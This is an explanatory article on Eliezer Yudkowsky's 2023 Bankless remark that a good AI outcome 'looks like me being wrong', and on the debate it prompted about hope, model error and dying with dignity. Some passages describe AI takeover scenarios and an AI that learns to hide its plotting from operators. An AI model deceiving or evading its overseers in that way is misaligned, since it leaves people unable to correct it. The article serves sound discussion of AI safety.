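# Yudkowsky's Bankless remark that a good outcome from AI "looks like me being wrong"

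## What Yudkowsky said on Bankless

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has worked for more than twenty years on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the problem, and started LessWrong, a community blog where much of the debate about it takes place. His opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call him the "central figure" of the AI safety community and treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical statement of the case. In February 2023, a host of the Bankless podcast asked him what a good outcome from AI would look like. He answered, "It looks like me being wrong." People often paraphrase this as "humanity's best hope is that Yudkowsky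 is wrong", which is close to what he said but not the same.

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Their interview with Yudkowsky came out on 20 February 2023 as episode 159, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Adams began by asking how worried listeners should be about it. Yudkowsky said the danger from ChatGPT itself was zero because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. He had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical. Soon after the episode's release, the hosts brought him back for a live session on Twitter, where they asked him listeners' questions.

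Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. On the show, Yudkowsky defined a superintelligence as an AI that beats any human, and all of human civilisation, at every cognitive task. He explained the idea with Stockfish, a chess program. A human player can't improve on Stockfish's moves or predict them, since anyone who could predict them would be just as good at chess, but the player can still predict that Stockfish will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky said he could not predict what a superintelligence would do, but he expected it to achieve its goals.

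By the time Adams asked about good outcomes, an hour into the episode, Yudkowsky had explained why he expected a superintelligent AI to want something that left no room for people. He argued that nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into an AI system. Developers adjust a system until its behaviour scores well on some measure, but a system that scores well need not want the thing they were measuring. His example was evolution, which for millions of generations selected humans only for how well they spread their genes, yet produced humans who had no concept of a gene and later invented condoms. His test for alignment was much more modest than making an AI moral. It was to get a powerful AI to copy a single strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect, and he did not think anyone could do that. The AI would destroy people because it had another use for their atoms,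 not because it hated them. Researchers in other sciences have got past their naive early ideas by failing and trying again, and he thought they could solve alignment too if they had 50 years of unlimited retries. But he argued that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### The question and the reply

Adams reasoned that Yudkowsky must have more than zero hope because he was still working on alignment. He then asked whether a good outcome was possible, what it would look like, and how to achieve it. Yudkowsky's reply, "It looks like me being wrong", directly answers only the second question, though it implies a yes to the first. He did not answer the third at that point.

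Yudkowsky went on to say, "I basically don't see on-model hopeful outcomes at this point." The "model" here is his whole picture of how AI will develop and how hard alignment is, not an AI system. An on-model outcome is one that could happen if that picture is right, so he was saying that he could find no way for things to go well unless it was wrong. The words "at this point" also matter, because he said people had not done what it would take to "earn a good outcome", and later in the episode he added that humanity had once had more time and had squandered it.

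He also did not think luck would make up for the missing work, saying "this is not a case where you get a good outcome by accident." He compared the situation to a team that is writing a new operating system and has heard of computer security but doubts that it is so hard. He said the chance that they produce a secure system is "effectively zero".

Then he came back to his own errors, saying, "I have to be wrong about something—which I certainly am." He was admitting, as any sensible forecaster would, that a picture this large has mistakes in it somewhere, without retracting his overall view. For a good outcome, he has to be wrong "in a way that makes the problem easier rather than harder". He thought an error of that kind would be surprising, as it would be if the builders of a first rocket got something wrong and it flew twice as high as planned.

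### What he added later

Some minutes later, Hoffman asked him whether all hope was lost. Yudkowsky said he would keep fighting until the end, "which I wouldn't do if I had literally zero hope". He had earlier said that he would have to be wrong for things to go well, but now he said more mildly that he "could still be wrong" in a way that made the problem much easier than it looked. Holding on to that chance, he said, was how one would "go down fighting with dignity".

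He also mentioned some ways he might be wrong. Near the start, he said he hoped that language models would stall with the current generation or the next, and that a ten-year "AI winter", a slump in the field, would follow, but he added that he did not predict this. Later he suggested that people with a talent for breaking things, such as those who test cryptography by attacking it, might turn to AI systems and discover that these were easier to align than he suspected. At the end, he allowed that someone might have a bright idea after hearing the episode, though it would have to be better than most. He mainly expected the episode to do more harm than good, by prompting people to bring forward ideas he had rejected twenty years before.

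When Adams asked what he wanted listeners to take away, Yudkowsky offered little beyond a plea not to make things worse. "But I have no winning strategy," he said, and he called his appearance an experiment. "I suspect that if there's hope at all, it comes from a technical solution," he said, because technical problems at least have solutions in principle, even though the world was not on course to solve this one. He thought anyone counting on a political solution had failed to understand the technical problem. Such people imagine that they need to stop some bad actor, but in his view nobody can build the AI safely, and it keeps getting easier to build.

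The passage closest to the popular paraphrase is in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. Hoffman asked how much room Yudkowsky left for a "reverse black swan", a rare, unforeseen and welcome event, such as someone finding a solution to alignment that nobody can see today. Yudkowsky granted that "that hope is all that's left, and all that I'm pursuing", but said the feedback he had received from pursuing it suggested that the hope was not very large. A patient with stage-four cancer may still rally, he said, but that is not what usually happens. Most of the newcomers he had watched bring their ingenuity to the problem "invent the same small handful of bad solutions". He did not doubt that human ingenuity could solve alignment eventually, only that it could do so before OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, blew up the world.

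At the end of that session, Adams asked a version of his original question again: if humanity is alive and well in a hundred years, alongside a superintelligence, how did it happen? "I predict alignment was solved," Yudkowsky said, this time without mentioning being wrong. He rejected the word "coexistence", which he thought came from a bad analogy with humans and cows, and expected that if people survived at all, the superintelligences would be treating them quite nicely. His reply on the podcast had been about his own beliefs, but it is consistent with this more literal answer about the world, because if somebody solves alignment in time, he was wrong to think that nobody would.

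### The quotation and the paraphrase

Yudkowsky was answering an interviewer's question when he said what a good outcome would imply about his own beliefs. He did not use the phrase "best hope", which suggests that he had compared several hopes and was recommending one. The paraphrase as a whole also sounds like a thesis he had come on the show to announce, and it leaves out which way he would have to be wrong. If alignment is harder than he thinks, or dangerous systems arrive sooner, he is wrong but nobody is better off.

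The paraphrase is still partly defensible. By the follow-up session, Yudkowsky was describing one hope as all that was left, which is if anything stronger than "best". But that hope was for a solution that someone would still have to find, and a listener who thinks survival depends only on a flaw in his argument has missed this.

Yudkowsky also had some fairly definite ideas about what success would require, though the paraphrase can give the impression that he had none. Before the question about good outcomes, Hoffman had offered him "God mode" over AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters (the banks of processors on which companies train AI) and move the famous scientists and the talented youngsters to a big island. Their main job would be to invent a different kind of AI, since he could see little to do with the present kind, which he called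 "giant inscrutable matrices". He was sure that a way existed and that people could find it if they got to try over and over. After the question, he said that with the backing of a major government, real security precautions and more than $10 billion, one could run "a whole Manhattan Project" on alignment.

He had doubts about all of this. He said a decade on the island was "really not a lot of time", and he said of the real world, "I'm not sure there's enough time left now." Asked how long that might be, he said he could not know, then offered three years or fifteen, and added that he did not really see fifty without some giant catastrophe to civilisation. So his model allowed for success, given decades, a world willing to stop, and freedom to fail. He saw no hopeful outcomes on it in the sense that he could not find a route to success from where things stood in February 2023.

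### The transcripts

A LessWrong user named remember made an early transcript of the episode, saying that no full one existed, and posted it on the site with Andrea Miotti. It had many errors. About two weeks after the episode, Rob Bensinger published a corrected transcript, along with a sample of the corrections, chosen from places where the errors might have misled readers. In one of these places, the early version had attributed Yudkowsky's remark that the AI "doesn't hate you" to Adams. Another comes directly after the passage about being wrong. There, the early version left out an exchange between the rocket comparison and the next analogy, in which Hoffman added that the usual result of a mistake is that the rocket blows up, and Yudkowsky agreed.

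Bensinger's sample has no correction to "It looks like me being wrong", or to anything between that line and the rocket. The makers of the early transcript have since copied his text into their own post, so the word-for-word match between the two in this passage doesn't independently confirm the wording. Both even have the same typo a few lines later, "O rather" for "Or rather".

Another LessWrong user, vonk, posted a transcript of the follow-up session after spending more than eight hours correcting the output of transcription software. Readers still found many mistakes in it, including some in Hoffman's question about black swans. The post now carries Bensinger's corrected version too. The line about the hope that is left comes from that version, which still marks a word later in the same answer as inaudible.

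Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, made a separate transcription for his long rebuttal, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). The transcription starts at "I have to be wrong about something", so it doesn't include the famous sentence. From there it differs only slightly from Bensinger's, for example in having "which makes the problem easier" instead of "in a way that makes the problem easier".

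The only difference that might affect the meaning is a comma. Both versions end the sentence with a reference to people who don't think alignment is "going to be all that hard". Pope puts a comma between "harder" and these words, and Bensinger doesn't. On rereading the transcription, Pope noticed that the words could instead begin the next sentence, about the rocket. Yudkowsky would then be warning the optimists that their own mistakes were unlikely to be lucky ones. Pope decided, from the way Yudkowsky speaks in the clip and from Bensinger's transcript, that Yudkowsky was still talking about himself. Pope's objection is to the remark with that meaning.

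## Hope that depends on an error in one's own model

When Yudkowsky said on Bankless that he saw no "on-model" hopeful outcomes, he was distinguishing hope that fits one's model from hope that the model is wrong. A patient whose disease kills one person in ten can accept everything the doctors say and still expect to recover. If the doctors think nobody survives the disease, the patient can only hope that they have made a mistake. Yudkowsky had had only this second kind of hope since at least September 2021, seventeen months before the podcast.

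That month he took questions in a private chat room from invited guests, who stayed anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript in November 2021 as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were their dictator. He first replied, "I don't know." He saw no way out through hard work alone, but said people could hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and try to prepare for it without knowing what it would be. He was already describing this preparation as a way to die "with more dignity".

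Later in the chat he used "positive model violation" as another name for a miracle. The one he most wanted was technical, since he thought the field was "waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all". He did not expect a technical miracle to save anyone by itself, because whoever had it would still need time to do the work, and would have to do it without publishing steps that a rival could copy. He wanted somebody to start building closed research projects with trustworthy staff, because he thought any world that got a lucky break would need them to use it.

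The word "miracle" caused some confusion. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky by text in the same period, said the word had suggested a probability so negligible that he had not taken talk of preparing for a miracle as practical advice. He asked whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky answered that it was less, but he attributed much of that to how unprepared people were to exploit a lucky break, and less to the odds of getting one. A few months later, Rob Bensinger explained on LessWrong that "miracle" here meant a "surprising positive model violation", not a "positive event of negligible probability". He suggested that people think about which miracles were relatively plausible and what evidence would quickly show that one was under way.

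Yudkowsky told Ngo that if somebody showed him a design for a perpetual motion machine, he would say only that nobody can build one. His theory of AI did not have the kind of support that thermodynamics has, so he said what he thought would happen and added that "we can be on the lookout for a miracle too". He had left some probability for his model being wrong, and a miracle in this sense is whatever might happen in that case.

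### How much of the hope comes from error

An example with invented numbers shows why a pessimist would talk this way. Suppose a forecaster is 95% confident in a model that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, and thinks the chance would be 30% if the model is wrong. The possibility that the model is right contributes 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.1%, to the total chance of survival. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5%. The total is about 1.6%, and about 94% of it comes from the model being wrong. If the forecaster learned only that humanity had survived, they should conclude that the model was very probably wrong.

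The other rows of this table, which are just as invented, change one number at a time.

| Confidence in the model | Survival if it is right | Survival if it is wrong | Total survival | Share of the total that comes from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 30% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 30% | 15% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.15% | 34% |

The first two forecasters could both say that a good outcome "looks like me being wrong", although one has nearly ten times as much hope as the other. Anyone whose model gives almost no chance of survival has to say this, whether the model is good or bad, so the remark gives a listener no evidence about AI. A confident optimist could likewise say that a catastrophe would look like the optimist being wrong.

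In the third row, the forecaster thinks that probably no one would survive even if the model is wrong, so most of the little hope left is on-model again. With 95% confidence in the model and a 0.1% chance of survival if it is right, the two sources of hope contribute equally when the chance of survival if it is wrong is about 2%. The forecaster's hope therefore depends heavily on how likely an error is to help. Yudkowsky used his remarks about the operating system and the rocket to argue that an error is unlikely to help.

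### The argument that errors rarely help

Yudkowsky began from the premise that he was certainly wrong about something, which nobody in the dispute denies. He added that in engineering, when people attempt something hard for the first time and misunderstand part of it, their mistake rarely makes the thing work better than they planned. He concluded that his own mistakes, whatever they were, would probably not make alignment easy.

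His first example, a secure operating system, is something people don't build by accident. It has to withstand every attack that a clever opponent thinks of, and a team that doubts security is hard will not look for most of them. Later in the episode he described such a team adding a password file and declaring the system secure, a belief that nothing corrects until a smart attacker arrives. He said that computer security had learned its lessons from such disasters, but people can't learn that way if the first disaster kills everyone.

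Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is meant to show that surprises are more likely to be bad than good. A builder's mistake could send the rocket twice as high, on half the fuel and with easier steering, only if it improved several things at once in a machine where most unplanned changes do damage.

Two months after the podcast, SpaceX's new Starship rocket exploded on its first full test flight, and Yudkowsky made a related point about it on Twitter. He argued that a species able to get superintelligence right on the first try would find it easy to do the same with a rocket, and that "We're not a kind of thing that can do that." Several readers objected that SpaceX could afford to lose a rocket and had not tried very hard to avoid it. One of them argued on LessWrong that the explosion showed only that a flawless first flight would have cost more, by at least 1% and maybe 10%. The same reader thought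 Yudkowsky was conflating being unable to retry after a failure with being unable to experiment beforehand. Engineers who can't retry may still be able to run plenty of experiments first. This is a fair criticism of the Starship example, and it also weakens the engineering premise, since builders who can experiment will find many of their mistakes before the attempt that counts.

Pope doubted that rockets or security were the right comparison. He pointed out that a rocket will explode if somebody doubles the size of its fuel tanks and changes nothing else, whereas an AI model often works fine when a developer doubles its size. Larger models also tend to learn faster and to be more robust. In security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Training does not adapt to defeat the people running it, so Pope thought an alignment method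 that worked 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. A defender of Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the whole point of artificial intelligence was the intelligence, and that a misaligned system would itself be the attacker. Pope agreed that it would be, once somebody had created one, but said that the process of creating it was not an adversary. Neither gave evidence about systems much smarter than people, so their disagreement about the analogy remains largely unresolved.

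### Pope's objection

Pope argued in March 2023 that even if the rocket is a good comparison, Yudkowsky had mistaken his own role in it. An engineer building a rocket gives reasons why it will work. Yudkowsky is more like an outside commentator who gives reasons why the design is doomed. If the commentator turns out to be wrong about something, the rocket is more likely to fly, whereas a mistake by the engineer would make it less likely to.

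That is why it mattered to Pope whose errors Yudkowsky meant. Pope disliked the rocket analogy, but he would otherwise have accepted a warning to optimists, because an optimist who discovers a mistake should become less optimistic. But Pope believed Yudkowsky meant his own errors. He called this "an extremely serious mistake" and said he was "completely baffled" by it.

Pope was relying on a rule of probability that LessWrong writers call conservation of expected evidence. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after looking at new evidence, with each weighted by how likely it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of doom at 90%. They are about to check their reasoning, and they see a 30% chance of finding an error that would lower the figure to 80%. The 70% chance of finding no error has to balance this:

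0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × *x* = 90%, so *x* ≈ 94%.

If finding an error would be good news, finding none is bad news and should raise the person's estimate from 90% to about 94%. They can't consistently stay at 90% when the check finds nothing and go down when it finds an error. They also can't expect to become more pessimistic whatever the check finds, because then they should already be more pessimistic. Pope thought Yudkowsky came close to this second mistake, because he sounded as though he would treat evidence against his beliefs as a reason for more pessimism.

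Pope could think of one position from which that would make sense. Before looking at any arguments, someone might believe that the chance of surviving AI was one in a million, and then find enough encouraging arguments to raise it to one in ten thousand. Their specific arguments would all be hopeful, so an error in one of them would be bad news. Pope said he didn't get that impression from Yudkowsky's other statements, and he seems right, since Yudkowsky spent most of the podcast giving reasons to expect disaster.

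The rule does leave Yudkowsky more room than Pope allowed, however. Yudkowsky had said that he was certainly wrong about something, not just that he might find an error, so his estimate ought to account for the error's existence already. Only learning which error it is can change the estimate. And when an estimate of doom is already very high, it can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose someone at 98% expects nine errors in ten to push the figure up to 99% and the tenth to bring it down to 89%. The average is still 98%, so this person can say, without breaking any rule of probability, that most errors will be unwelcome and that a helpful one would be a surprise.

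So Yudkowsky could consistently say that a helpful error would surprise him. But he would still need a reason to think that most errors are unhelpful, and the only one he offered was the rocket analogy. Pope's answer addresses that reason. If most of Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI are part of his case for doom, then an error in most of them would weaken that case.

### Builders, critics and heat shields

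The commenter who defended Yudkowsky most fully under Pope's post accepted that he was talking about himself but denied that he expected every error to bring bad news. On this reading, Yudkowsky was asking whether a design does better than planned on several important measures, does worse, or fails completely when the engineer is wrong about how it works. Engineers usually expect to be disappointed, which implies that plans tend to be too optimistic. The commenter added that "arguments aren't Bayesians". A plan is an argument that ends in a promised result, and it can be predictably too optimistic. The rule about averages applies to the person judging the plan, who should already have allowed for that optimism. The commenter said Yudkowsky would be wrong if engineers' plans were on average accurate or too pessimistic.

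This explains well why builders' mistakes tend to hurt them, but it does not show that a critic's mistakes do. Another commenter, who agreed with Pope about the rocket, described how critics go wrong. Anyone judging a hard project in advance has to list the possible problems and then look for a solution to each. A critic of an early spacecraft might see that the heat of re-entry would destroy it, but not foresee that somebody would invent a heat-resistant tile. The critic would have been right about the problem but too pessimistic about the spacecraft. The commenter didn't think this was a particularly unusual way to be wrong.

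Someone replied that Yudkowsky was making a different claim, that builders seldom solve a technical problem without noticing it. Thomas Edison thought hard about what to use for the filament of a light bulb, and the change to tungsten still took decades. It would have been strange if he had hit on tungsten without thinking about filaments at all. This argument fits the operating system story well, because the developers in it are not trying very hard to solve the problem. It fits less well with a field where many people are deliberately working on alignment and the hope is that one of them will invent the tile. Yudkowsky discounted that hope for a separate reason, which was that he had watched newcomers produce the same few bad solutions.

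When pressed, the commenter who had replied conceded much of the point and gave what may be the clearest statement of the argument. Things are usually harder than people think, as they would be if Yudkowsky is right and the optimists are wrong. If he is wrong and they are right, things are easier than people think, which is unusual. But "people" includes both the builders, who tend to underestimate difficulty, and Yudkowsky, who is watching from outside and may well overestimate it. The commenter also wished Yudkowsky had said whether the experience that ought to count belongs to people who make AI systems capable or to people who get them to do what someone wants.

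Another commenter thought the needed invention already existed in pretraining from human feedback, a method in which developers use human preferences from the start of a language model's training instead of waiting until the end. The commenter said the method was cause for much more optimism because the alignment it produced seemed to improve as the models did. Other readers in the discussion doubted that results with the language models of that time would carry over to far more dangerous systems. If they do, this is the sort of violation of his own model that Yudkowsky said he was hoping for.

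### Which way his known errors went

Another way to test the argument is to look at mistakes Yudkowsky has made. Pope's best example comes from an argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's plan needed a complicated, recursive training scheme to work on the first try after about six extra months of effort. Yudkowsky said that in a world where that could happen, "GANs worked on the first try too". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an early type of image generator in which one network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones. GANs have a reputation for being finicky, and Yudkowsky assumed they could not have worked straight away. But according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, GANs did work on the first try, with less than 24 hours of work.

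Yudkowsky had chosen this example himself to gauge how often new ideas in machine learning work the first time, and he erred on the pessimistic side. Even the commenter who defended him on the rocket counted this against him. But the commenter had also heard rumours that many others had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded, and thought it more likely that Goodfellow was unusually good at this than that GANs were easy. This is hard to check because researchers rarely publish their failures. If the rumours are true, Yudkowsky's pessimism was closer to right for the field as a whole, though he was still wrong about Goodfellow.

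Some of his other errors went the opposite way. When a guest in the 2021 chat asked how likely it was that AI would improve very suddenly, he recalled his old debate on the subject with the economist Robin Hanson and said that events had since gone further in his direction than the position he had defended. On Bankless he admitted that he had not foreseen ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had underestimated how soon AI would be able to do such things, and in his view faster progress means less time to solve alignment.

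These cases show some pattern, but they are far too few to settle which way his errors usually fall. When he underestimated what AI systems would soon do, the mistake was bad news on his own view. The GAN mistake is harder to classify. If new training methods work the first time more often than he thought, that is encouraging for people trying to invent an alignment method, but it also helps those racing to build the dangerous systems. None of these errors is directly about how hard it is to align a superintelligence. An error about that would matter most, but nobody can yet check whether he has made one.

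Yudkowsky replied under Pope's post, but they did not discuss which way Yudkowsky's errors were likely to point. He called the post "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope chose a passage on whether current AI systems improve themselves, and said he would most like an answer on the comparison between evolution and AI training. Yudkowsky said Pope had completely misunderstood the remark about self-improvement. He was also surprised that anyone would choose to engage with an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested that Pope pick an item from Yudkowsky's written list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope had already answered one of those items in an earlier post on the evolution comparison.

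## Dying with dignity, and the later call for a halt

Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that holding on to the chance of being wrong was how one would "go down fighting with dignity". Regular readers of LessWrong already knew the phrase. He had talked about dying with dignity in discussions that MIRI published from November 2021, and he put the phrase in the title of a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, more than ten months before the podcast.

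In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky mostly used dignity to rank ways of failing. He imagined an AI that openly plots against its operators, then seems to stop because it has learned to hide its plotting. Operators who congratulate themselves on having fixed it die with very little dignity. They would have even less if they set aside some situations for testing the AI, saw it misbehave in them and carried on anyway, and less again if they never thought of such a test. Operators who were frightened by the early signs and stopped to work on alignment would die with what he called "unrealistic amounts of dignity", though he thought they would fail too, or that somebody else would go ahead without them.

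### The post of April 2022

Yudkowsky opened the post by saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so the people working on it should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He worried that they might see no reason to go on working if doubling the chance of survival only took it, in his rounding, from 0% to 0%. But he thought they could still reach the goal of making the failure less shameful.

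One of his examples was Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, Olah's work would let somebody warn a company's managers that their AI might be planning to deceive them. He expected the managers to find reasons to continue, and thought that if they did stop, another company would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He still thought it better for humanity to have had the warning. He also thought it better that MIRI had tried and failed to solve alignment, because it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

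He then gave what he called the "real subtext", that people might survive if they turned out to be wrong about something fundamental, "in a way that makes things easier rather than harder". This is very close to what he later said on Bankless, and both passages mention the rocket. So when Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky gave an answer he had worked out well before.

The post also returns to his point from the 2021 chat that people have to be prepared to use a miracle. The discovery of a reliable way to read an AI system's goals, for example, would help a company far more if its managers already listened to warnings. Preparing to fail with dignity is therefore largely the same work as preparing to use a miracle. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity could in principle mean nobody died, but he told readers not to set their hearts on it.

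### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity, only half in jest, by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% doubles the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, and raising it from 50% to about 67% doubles them from 1:1 to 2:1. A project that did either would earn one bit, although the first adds about one percentage point and the second about 17. Bits add up, so going from 1% to 50% would take between six and seven. Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits and later bad news to outweigh them.

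For someone who knows what two projects would achieve, the measure doesn't change which is better, because from the same starting point, whichever raises the log odds more also raises the plain probability more. But it helps people with different starting points talk to each other. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose plan Yudkowsky had compared to GANs, commented that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but liked this part. He supposed that he put the risk of doom at 20%, that Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and that researchers then made a spectacular breakthrough. His own figure might halve to 10%, while Yudkowsky's might fall only to 98%. In log odds, the two gains are almost the same, at about 1.2 and 1.0 bits. Another commenter compared the two men to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that the shore lies to the west and can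 agree on how far they have swum, even if they disagree wildly about how far away the shore is.

Christiano also sketched why this might be more than a convenient way of talking. Suppose alignment research has to reach some quality *t* to succeed, and its eventual quality is uncertain, following a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean *m* and spread *s*. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is then

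(*m* − *t*) / *s*.

Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s*, whatever the value of *t*. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about how hard the problem is (*t*) should therefore give a piece of research the same credit. This depends on the choice of curve. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, someone who thought success very unlikely would credit the same research with more bits than someone who put the probability near 50%.

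### Hoping for an error without assuming one

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had already rejected the argument that everyone should act as though he is wrong because, if he is right, they are dead whatever they do. A listener could mistakenly draw that conclusion from the Bankless remark. In the post, an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean leaving reality for "a fake world you can save more easily".

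He thought that some miracle was much more likely than the particular one a given plan required, and that people who had bet on one miracle would be unable to use a different one. He also thought that such people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make five, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%. He wrote that an argument from expected utility might justify making at most one such assumption ever.

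He also thought clever schemes were much less likely to work than they seemed. One that looked certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He offered no data for these figures, only the comparison with rockets and computer security, so a reader who rejects that comparison has little reason to accept them. His point about piling up assumptions doesn't depend on the comparison. He applied similar reasoning to lying and to extreme or unethical acts, which he said would not save the world anyway.

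Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky meant what the post said, given that it appeared on April 1. Its last imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!", before advising the reader to work out what is true. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in a comment that the only jokes were this answer and the title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although "0%" was not literal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed the comment. Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to think in these terms. Its researchers also differed in how pessimistic they were. Five of them had answered his survey a year earlier, putting the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

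### Objections to the phrase

The best-known protest under the post came from a user called AI_WAIFU, who argued that on an emotional level the goal of dying with dignity was "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, and did not want to survive and look back on having settled for dignity. Yudkowsky had tried to preempt this objection. When an imaginary reader asked whether dignity meant accepting death, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous", because acceptance would not improve the log odds. That answer clarifies what he meant by the word, but AI_WAIFU was objecting to its effect on people. A colleague of Yudkowsky's replied that both attitudes could go wrong, one by making people lose motivation and the other by making them lose touch with reality, and suggested that people use whichever worked for them.

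Jeffrey Ladish made a similar complaint in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), pointing out that a web search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds material about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind may be certain to lose by playing safe, so a good player works out which few draws, called "outs", could still win the game and plays as if one of them were coming. Ladish thought that his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed.

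Several commenters thought the game was a poor guide, because a Magic player knows what is in the deck. People working on AI don't know all their outs, and while pursuing one they know about, they may wreck several they haven't noticed. One commenter feared that a person who believed only one way to win was left could talk themselves into something reckless, and noted that it is much easier to do huge damage than to solve alignment. Ladish, who had warned against violent and crazy plans, answered that the bigger problem was a shortage of people trying to make good ones. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. That is one anecdote, and nobody in the discussion had better evidence of how either slogan affects the people who adopt it. Ladish was confident only that "dying with dignity" was bad for him.

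Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed about the facts. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI even with "minimal dignity", meaning no growth in the field of AI safety and no surprising discoveries from it. He thought AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Developers could train some of these systems to look for signs of danger in others, and could attack their own systems to find weaknesses. If this worked, safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and people could use the safe ones to do alignment research, improve computer security or convince governments of the danger.

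Karnofsky admitted that the picture was vague and that others would find it wishful. He also expected AI companies to train their systems in a less favourable way, by rewarding results without checking each step, and they have since moved far in that direction. He argued more broadly that successful human projects usually look messy from close up. Yudkowsky had ruled out an accidental good outcome, but Karnofsky thought one was possible.

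If Karnofsky was right that humanity's chances of survival were nowhere near zero, one more bit of log odds could add many percentage points to them, and a great deal of ordinary work was worth doing. He criticised people who thought that only a miracle could help for tending to value only buying time and finding brilliant researchers. He thought good security, industry standards and a decent reputation with regulators would help as well.

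### The call for a halt

Yudkowsky said on Bankless that he had no winning strategy. A little over five weeks later, on 29 March 2023, he published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. In an open letter published the same day, the signatories asked AI companies to pause for six months. Yudkowsky had declined to sign it because he thought they were asking for too little.

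Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. They would have to lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and said countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In an addendum two days later, he said he had meant the risk that the other side would retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

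Yudkowsky's "God mode" answer on Bankless had already included shutting down the GPU clusters. He had also mentioned a treaty under which the United States and China would attack Russia if it built too large a cluster, but only to ask, "How did we get there from here?" In TIME he set out what such an agreement should contain, but he still had no answer to that question. In the later addendum he wrote, "I expect that we all die," and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal.

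The day after the article appeared, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he had published it anyway. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said. He also thought it would be foolish and "lack dignity" not even to say what ought to be done. Patel worried that calling for a halt before the systems were dangerous would look like crying wolf. Yudkowsky answered that training methods would keep improving under any limit on computing power, so a halt that started later would leave less time before the systems became dangerous.

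Patel also asked what the world would do with the time. Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years. He hoped instead for ways to make people more intelligent, which he thought had a realistic chance of going right, unlike building a very smart AI. He had therefore considered exempting AI systems trained only on biology from the ban. He mentioned brain scanners that could teach people to notice when they were rationalising, and human minds copied into computers. He called the whole list "Hail Mary passes", after the desperate long throws in American football.

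His organisation, MIRI, took a similar turn. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably come before research. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers could make progress fast enough, but saw "a glimmer of hope" in how public discussion had changed since ChatGPT. MIRI would now work for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to the announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should leave it to smarter successors. One reader objected that copying minds into computers was many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years away. If so, the plan would need a very long halt. Another reader predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics and put people off technical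 work.

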